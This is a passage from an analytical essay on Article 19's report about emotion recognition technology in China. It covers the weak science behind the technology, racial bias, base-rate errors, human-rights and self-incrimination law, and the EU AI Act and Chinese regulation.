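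Ahmed and Marda could have filled this gap from a source they already cite. Barrett and colleagues also examined physiological signals and found no pattern that reliably distinguishes one emotion from another. In anger, for example, the skin's electrical conductance (a measure of sweating) may rise, fall or stay the same, and it can also rise in other emotions. Studies often report patterns that later studies fail to reproduce, even with the same methods. So even if a camera measured a suspect's pulse perfectly, the reading might not show whether he is guilty, frightened or ill.

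Other products rely on tiny head movements. The best-known is Vibraimage, which the Russian biometrics specialist Viktor Minkin has developed since about 2000. It uses video of a person's head to score traits and states such as aggression, stress, suspiciousness and charm. Wright tried it at the offices of its Japanese distributor. His aggression score was 52.4, just above the normal range of 20 to 50, and a director told him that he was potentially "a very aggressive person" and probably didn't know it. A claim like this is almost impossible to refute, because the subject's disagreement can be dismissed as a lack of self-knowledge.

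Wright found no reliable evidence that Vibraimage works, and many of the people promoting it had commercial ties to its distributors. It was still officially certified for use by Chinese police, who had used it in Zhejiang and Inner Mongolia to pick out suspects for questioning and detention. Alpha Hawkeye, which ran pilots in the same two regions, says it monitors a "vestibular emotional reflex", a supposed link between emotion and the sense of balance. The two products may be related, but this is only an inference from their similar claims and locations.

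Chinese carmakers often sell fatigue detection under the name "emotion recognition". The scientific objections to emotion recognition don't apply to fatigue detection, because a developer can check a drowsiness warning against the driver's reaction times or steering.

### Is it pseudoscience?

Article 19 calls the foundations of emotion recognition pseudoscientific. For Basic Emotion Theory, that is a stronger claim than the reviews Article 19 cites make. The theory makes testable predictions, and some have partly succeeded. Barrett and colleagues say that people make the predicted faces more often than chance would explain, for every emotion they examined except fear in one of the analyses. They add that facial movements carry real information, and that measuring them together with a great deal of context might eventually serve for diagnosis. A pulse reading, which vendors might point to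 in their multimodal systems, supplies only part of that context. It reflects the person's physical state at the time, but not their history, culture or immediate situation, which Barrett's team also includes.

Scientists are also still debating the question. Van Heijst (2025) contends that Basic Emotion Theory and Barrett's theory can complement each other because they address different questions about emotion. That position is hard to reconcile with the claim that scientists discredited Basic Emotion Theory decades ago. Article 19 is also not entirely consistent, since it says that science has disproved claims about inner feelings but notes in its introduction that many people think such claims are impossible to prove or disprove.

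"Pseudoscience" is a fair description of some of the products. Companies that claim to read charm from head movements, or criminal intent from a few seconds of video, go far beyond anything in the research, usually without publishing a test that could prove them wrong. The other products are more accurately described as unproven and probably unreliable for judging individuals, which is reason enough not to detain anyone based on a reading.

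### Errors that fall on some groups more than others

Unreliable software may also treat some people worse than others. Lauren Rhue tested this in *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions* (2018) by running official photographs of professional US basketball players through Microsoft's software and Face++, made by the Chinese company Megvii. Face++ rated Black players as angrier than white players even when both smiled to the same degree. Microsoft's software rated Black players as more contemptuous when their expressions were ambiguous, but the gap disappeared as their smiles widened.

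Nobody knows what the players were feeling, but if two groups smile equally and pose for the same kind of portrait, a consistent difference in their anger scores suggests that the software is reacting to something other than mood. Rhue tested two general-purpose programs, both now old, so we can't use her results to estimate how large the bias is in Chinese police products.

Article 19 found racial categories in software from some Chinese companies, including Baidu and Taigusys, with no stated reason for them. Software that records race alongside emotion would make it easy to single out a minority for extra attention. The categories alone don't show that any customer did this, but the reported trials on Uyghurs make it a reasonable fear.

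Ahmed and Marda also cite research showing that existing methods perform worse on children's faces. Schools were buying the technology, but Ahmed and Marda found that Chinese academic papers on classroom systems ignored this problem.

### Why a fairly accurate system would still flag the wrong people

Even a system that worked quite well would flag mostly harmless people if real threats were rare. In an invented example, 100,000 travellers pass through a station, and ten of them are real threats. The system catches 80% of the threats and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. It therefore flags eight threats and 9,999 harmless travellers, so only about one in 1,250 people flagged is a threat. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% would still leave about 125 harmless people flagged for every threat caught.

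Such a system would still find eight times as many threats as random selection, since police who picked 10,007 travellers at random would expect to find only one of the ten. That improvement could justify a quick look at a ticket, but not an interrogation. Nobody can make this judgement about the Chinese products, because it depends on the false-alarm rate, which the vendors' publicity and most of the scientific studies leave out.

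The calculation is much less damaging to interrogation software, because lying suspects are far more common than terrorists in a railway station. If 50 of 100 suspects were lying, a system with the same error rates would flag 45 people, 40 of whom would be lying. The case against using the software has to rest on the lack of evidence that it detects lies at all.

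## Why does the report want a total ban, and how far have laws gone?

Ahmed and Marda give two reasons for banning emotion recognition. The first is that it doesn't work, so using it can't be a necessary limit on anyone's rights. The second is that if it did work, it would let police officers, teachers and employers see feelings people had chosen to keep private. Vendors promise more accurate software, which would weaken the first reason but make this intrusion worse.

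The first reason depends on the scientific evidence, which is strong against judging individuals by their faces but has little bearing on uses such as detecting closed eyes. The second depends on how much protection private feelings deserve, which experiments can't settle.

### When a state may limit a right

Ahmed and Marda assess the technology against the ICCPR, the UN treaty on civil and political rights. China signed it in 1998 but had not ratified it when they wrote. They say China is bound by it "to some degree". A state that has only signed a treaty must avoid defeating its purpose, which is a much weaker duty than obeying every article.

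Under the treaty, states may limit most rights if they meet four conditions. The limit must have a basis in law that is clear enough for people to know when it applies. It must pursue a legitimate aim, such as public safety. It must be necessary, meaning that it serves that aim in practice and no milder measure would achieve it. It must also be proportionate, so the harm can't outweigh the benefit. A measure that fails any of these conditions violates the right.

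A proposal from four researchers at the Xi'an Highway Research Institute shows how the test works. They suggested reading drivers' micro-expressions at toll booths to pick out those likely to evade the toll. The results would go into a "highway traveller credit database" that the operators could share with the Ministry of Public Security. Collecting tolls is a legitimate aim. But some Chinese toll booths already had number-plate readers and facial recognition to track evaders, so reading drivers' feelings as well seems unnecessary. Scanning every driver to recover a few unpaid tolls would also be disproportionate. Ahmed and Marda found no sign that anyone planned to carry out the proposal.

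The Sichuan Police College paper on finding "Tibetan independence elements" fails more badly. Keeping weapons off the roads into Tibet would be a legitimate aim, but identifying people by their political opinions is not. There is also no reason to think that a micro-expression can reveal a view about Tibet, so a traveller who was merely afraid of the police could be marked as a separatist. If the system did work, it would expose the opinions of people who had said nothing, although freedom of expression includes the right to stay silent. The proposal is therefore unacceptable on either of Ahmed and Marda's grounds, but it is an extreme case and is little help in judging milder uses.

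### Privacy, expression, protest and discrimination

The privacy argument is the strongest. A camera used to find a few dangerous people has to analyse everyone who walks past, usually without asking them, and the police or a company can then use the data for something else. Ahmed and Marda quote a 2018 warning from the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights that states were starting vast biometric projects without adequate legal safeguards.

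On freedom of expression, Emotional Entanglement mainly warns that people who know software is analyzing their faces will put on whatever face scores well. The Hangzhou pupils did this when they learned to stare straight ahead. This harm would remain even if the readings were useless.

Ahmed and Marda have weaker evidence on protest. They cite police forces that used facial recognition on demonstrators, but no protest at which anyone used emotion recognition. Their closest example is a paper by researchers at a police college in Gansu, who regretted that Chinese facial recognition systems lacked data on residents of Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan. The researchers proposed using micro-expressions to flag "dangerous" people whom the databases missed. Ahmed and Marda note that this idea was ominous at a time when China was suppressing protests in Hong Kong.

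The software can discriminate even if it treats every face identically. Some people find border checks more stressful than others do, often because officers have stopped them before, and a system that looks for stress will pick them out again. In a classroom, a pupil with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder may look inattentive by the standards of her classmates. None of the companies that claimed to detect such conditions explained how their products would allow for this.

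These arguments mostly support the first ground, or apply whether or not the software works. The second ground is harder to defend under the four-part test, because a system that reliably found bombers might well pass. Ahmed and Marda appeal to human dignity to rule that out. They might have done better to rely on freedom of thought and the right to hold opinions, which states may not limit under the ICCPR, but freedom of thought isn't among the five rights they analyse. They would also have had to show that a passing feeling counts as a thought or an opinion.

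### Can a face testify against its owner?

Article 14(3)(g) of the ICCPR gives anyone facing a criminal charge the right "not to be compelled to testify against himself or to confess guilt". The clearest violations involve words. According to the case digest *Right Against Self-Incrimination*, the UN Human Rights Committee found in 1981 that Uruguay had broken this rule by forcing a man named López Burgos to sign a statement incriminating himself. Ahmed and Marda argue that emotion recognition also violates Article 14(3)(g), because it uses a suspect's face to signal guilt.

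Some Chinese police researchers openly wanted a way around suspects' silence. A 2014 paper from the People's Public Security University of China complained that the new Criminal Procedure Law, under which nobody can be forced to prove their own guilt, had made confessions harder to obtain, and recommended micro-expression analysis as the solution. Interrogators would mention names and objects connected with the crime, watch the suspect's face, and treat anything that produced a reaction as a clue. The method was meant for human observers, but software could do the same and could also search old recordings.

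EmoKit made a similar pitch. It described stricter rules on evidence, investigations and trials as a "market pain point" and said that local police, who had to solve cases quickly, "urgently need new technologies". Ahmed and Marda take this to mean that the software could help police get around the stricter rules. That is a fair inference, but EmoKit didn't say so, and it could also have meant that police needed better leads because they could no longer rely on forced confessions. Ahmed and Marda accept that some officers may sincerely believe the software protects suspects' rights.

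The main legal objection is that courts often treat the body differently from speech. In *Saunders v. United Kingdom* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights said that the right to silence does not cover material that exists independently of the suspect's will, such as blood, breath or DNA samples. If a reading of someone's face is like a blood sample, the right to silence would not stop the police from taking it.

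But the comparison is weak for interrogations. Alcohol is in a driver's blood whether or not anyone questions him, while a suspect reacts to a name only because an interrogator said it, and the reaction interests police only because it might reveal what he knows. The US Supreme Court noted this difference in *Schmerber v. California* (1966), when it allowed a forced blood test but suggested that lie detectors might draw out "essentially testimonial" responses. India's Supreme Court went further in 2010 and ruled that compulsory polygraph and brain tests violate the right against self-incrimination.

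Scholars are now having the same argument about machines that read brain activity. Escobar Veas, in *Brain-Reading Technologies and the Right Against Self-Incrimination* (2025), treats them as a challenge to the distinction between testimony and physical evidence. *Coercive Brain-Reading in Criminal Justice* argues that European human rights law, including freedom of thought and the right against self-incrimination, does not currently rule out their forced use. A law that might let police read a suspect's brain by force does not obviously forbid them to film his face.

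Ahmed and Marda's argument is therefore plausible for interrogations but not settled law. It is much weaker for cameras in stations, where nobody has charged or questioned the people walking past, and where privacy is the better objection. The argument also depends on the software detecting something. If the readings are close to random, the suspect hasn't testified, and the danger is instead that the police will treat a meaningless score as evidence against him.

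### What Ahmed and Marda ask for

Article 19 asks the Chinese government to ban the development, sale, transfer and use of emotion recognition, and to give people already affected by it a way to seek redress. It asks other governments to ban the technology too, including its import and export. It says companies should stop working on it, tell people who have been subjected to it, and set up a way for them to complain. It also asks civil society groups and academics to campaign for the ban and support further research.

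These demands go very far. The proposed international ban extends to the "conception" of the technology, which is a strange thing for a free-expression organisation to want to prohibit. Article 19 also wants campaigners to seek a ban on testing. But vendors' accuracy claims need independent tests, and without them the first argument for a ban would rest on old evidence as the technology changed. Ahmed and Marda presumably want research into the harms to continue, but they don't explain how a law would distinguish it from the research they want to stop.

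### Should there be exceptions?

One argument for a partial ban is that emotion recognition has medical uses. Affectiva, an American emotion recognition company, began with a device like Google Glass that helped autistic people read other people's social cues. A user who chooses to wear such a device can ignore it when it's wrong, and it doesn't give an official power over anyone, although the people being analyzed may not have agreed to it. Affectiva's co-founder Rosalind Picard said she was deeply worried by uses in places like China, but she responded by calling for safeguards. OpenGlobalRights' *How emotion recognition software strengthens dictatorships and threatens democracies* also acknowledges that the wider field could benefit society, but urges an international consensus against emotion recognition.

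Ahmed and Marda reply that medical claims tend to spread beyond medicine. Taigusys and EmoKit, which sell to the police, have mentioned autism, schizophrenia and depression as conditions they could diagnose or monitor. Meezao, which sells to schools, was testing whether types of smile could be early signs of epilepsy. Such products may hold people to a standard of normal behaviour that they can't meet, or expose them to discrimination. These are good reasons to keep diagnosis out of classrooms and police stations, but they don't show that a hospital should never use the technology. Ahmed and Marda say they didn't analyse medical uses in depth, yet their recommendations make no exception for them.

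An exception for safety is harder to define. In the Guardian interview that the Taipei Times reprinted, Chen Wei of Taigusys said that technology could have prevented a 2020 attack in Guangxi in which a security guard stabbed 41 people, but his system had no chance to stop that attack, so the claim is untested. Xinktech's chief executive proposed watching taxi drivers for signs of violence after drivers for the ride-hailing company Didi had murdered and raped passengers. An innocent driver could lose his job over a false alarm. By contrast, AI Now Institute's *Smile for the camera*, an article based partly on an interview with Ahmed, describes reading motorists' faces to improve their driving as benign.

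A sensible exception would depend on both the stated purpose of the reading and what happens after it. A driver who gets a dashboard warning can check it against how tired he feels, but a report to his employer or the police goes to someone who can punish him. A total ban is easier to enforce because no vendor can escape it by relabelling a product as a safety device, but it would also prohibit the dashboard warning if a company sold it as emotion recognition.

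### The EU AI Act

The European Union chose a partial ban. Since 2 February 2025, its AI Act has prohibited systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act's preamble gives reasons similar to Ahmed and Marda's: the science is doubtful, expressions vary between cultures, and employers and schools have power over the people they monitor.

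The police have even more power over a suspect, but the Act doesn't ban emotion recognition in interrogations. The European Parliament voted in 2023 to include policing and border control in the ban, but the final compromise left them out. The Act generally classes emotion recognition systems it doesn't prohibit as "high-risk", so their makers must manage the risks, document how the systems work, test their accuracy and allow for human oversight.

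These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The regulation lists emotion recognition among the biometric systems covered by the high-risk rules. It left the date of the original ban unchanged. The delay also didn't affect the duty to tell people when an emotion recognition system is operating on them, which has applied since 2 August 2026, as the National Law Review explains.

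A classroom camera like the one in Hangzhou would be illegal in the EU if it labelled pupils as sad or angry. The school's later version, which reportedly detected only heads on desks, might escape the ban because it records posture rather than emotion. It could still count as high-risk if the school used the scores to evaluate pupils' learning.

A European police force could lawfully buy interrogation software like EmoKit's if national law and the EU's data protection rules allowed it. Under the amended Act, the high-risk duties would begin in December 2027, but a model already on the market by then is exempt until its maker significantly changes the design, and the maker can keep selling new units of it. If the system is meant for public authorities, its makers and users have until 2 August 2030 to comply. The suspect might not know about the software, because the duty to inform people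 has an exception for systems that the law permits for investigating crime.

Even full compliance might not protect him, because a vendor could meet the accuracy requirement by reporting a high score for matching annotators' labels. The duties will help only if regulators ask what the score measures.

Detecting drowsy drivers is the easiest case. The Act's preamble says that emotions don't include physical states such as fatigue, and it gives the monitoring of tired drivers and pilots as an example. A separate EU law requires new cars to have a drowsiness warning. The VV7's anger detection, however, would probably fall under the high-risk rules when used on a private motorist. An employer who used it on delivery drivers would need a genuine safety reason, and playing livelier music is unlikely to count as one.

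### Chinese law

Ahmed and Marda discussed two Chinese bills that were still drafts. China adopted both in 2021, with the Data Security Law taking effect that September and the Personal Information Protection Law that November. The second is more relevant because it treats biometric data as sensitive and usually requires separate consent to process it. It also requires cameras in public places to be necessary for public security, and operators can't use the images for anything else without consent.

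The law therefore gives shoppers some protection from malls that analyse their moods, but gives travellers much less protection from the police, because public security is the purpose it allows. Ahmed and Marda had already seen this problem in an earlier Chinese standard, which waived consent for public safety and criminal investigations. Pupils' protection falls in between. A school may need consent, but Hu Ling, a professor in Shanghai, observed that parents won't risk a child's future by opposing an institution that can "evaluate, punish, and expel".

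Appealing to the constitution is unlikely to help because Chinese courts can't base their decisions on it, though a professor at Tsinghua University has invoked its principles of equality and liberty against facial recognition in subways. The Criminal Procedure Law protects suspects from having to prove their own guilt, but it also requires them to answer investigators truthfully.

China's facial recognition rules, in force since June 2025, define the technology as using a face to identify a person. They would cover a classroom camera's attendance function but not software that only classifies expressions. They also exempt developing and training facial recognition algorithms.

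The newest rules mention emotion directly but concern chatbots. Five government agencies issued them jointly, and they came into force on 15 July 2026 (Economic Information Daily, *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect*, 2026). Singer and Sheehan's *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them* (2026) describes the draft as aimed at addiction and other psychological harms. Providers must assess the safety of their services before launch, and again when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*.

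The draft would also have required providers to assess users' emotions and intervene when they found extreme distress. Making a form of emotion recognition compulsory is almost the opposite of what Ahmed and Marda wanted. However, a user's description of suicidal thoughts is much better evidence of distress than a facial expression caught on camera. The draft mainly covered services offered to the public, as Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* notes, so it was not designed for police interrogation rooms or classroom cameras.

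### Did the report influence any of this?

The report's documented influence is among campaigners and the press. Privacy International's *Emotion recognition deployed in China's schools* summarises the findings and repeats the call for a worldwide ban. The EU's later ban rests on similar reasoning, but that doesn't show that *Emotional Entanglement* influenced it. The EU's own data protection authorities called for a ban with narrow exceptions in June 2021, and the scientific criticisms were well known before Ahmed and Marda wrote. The 2026 amendment cites only EU documents.
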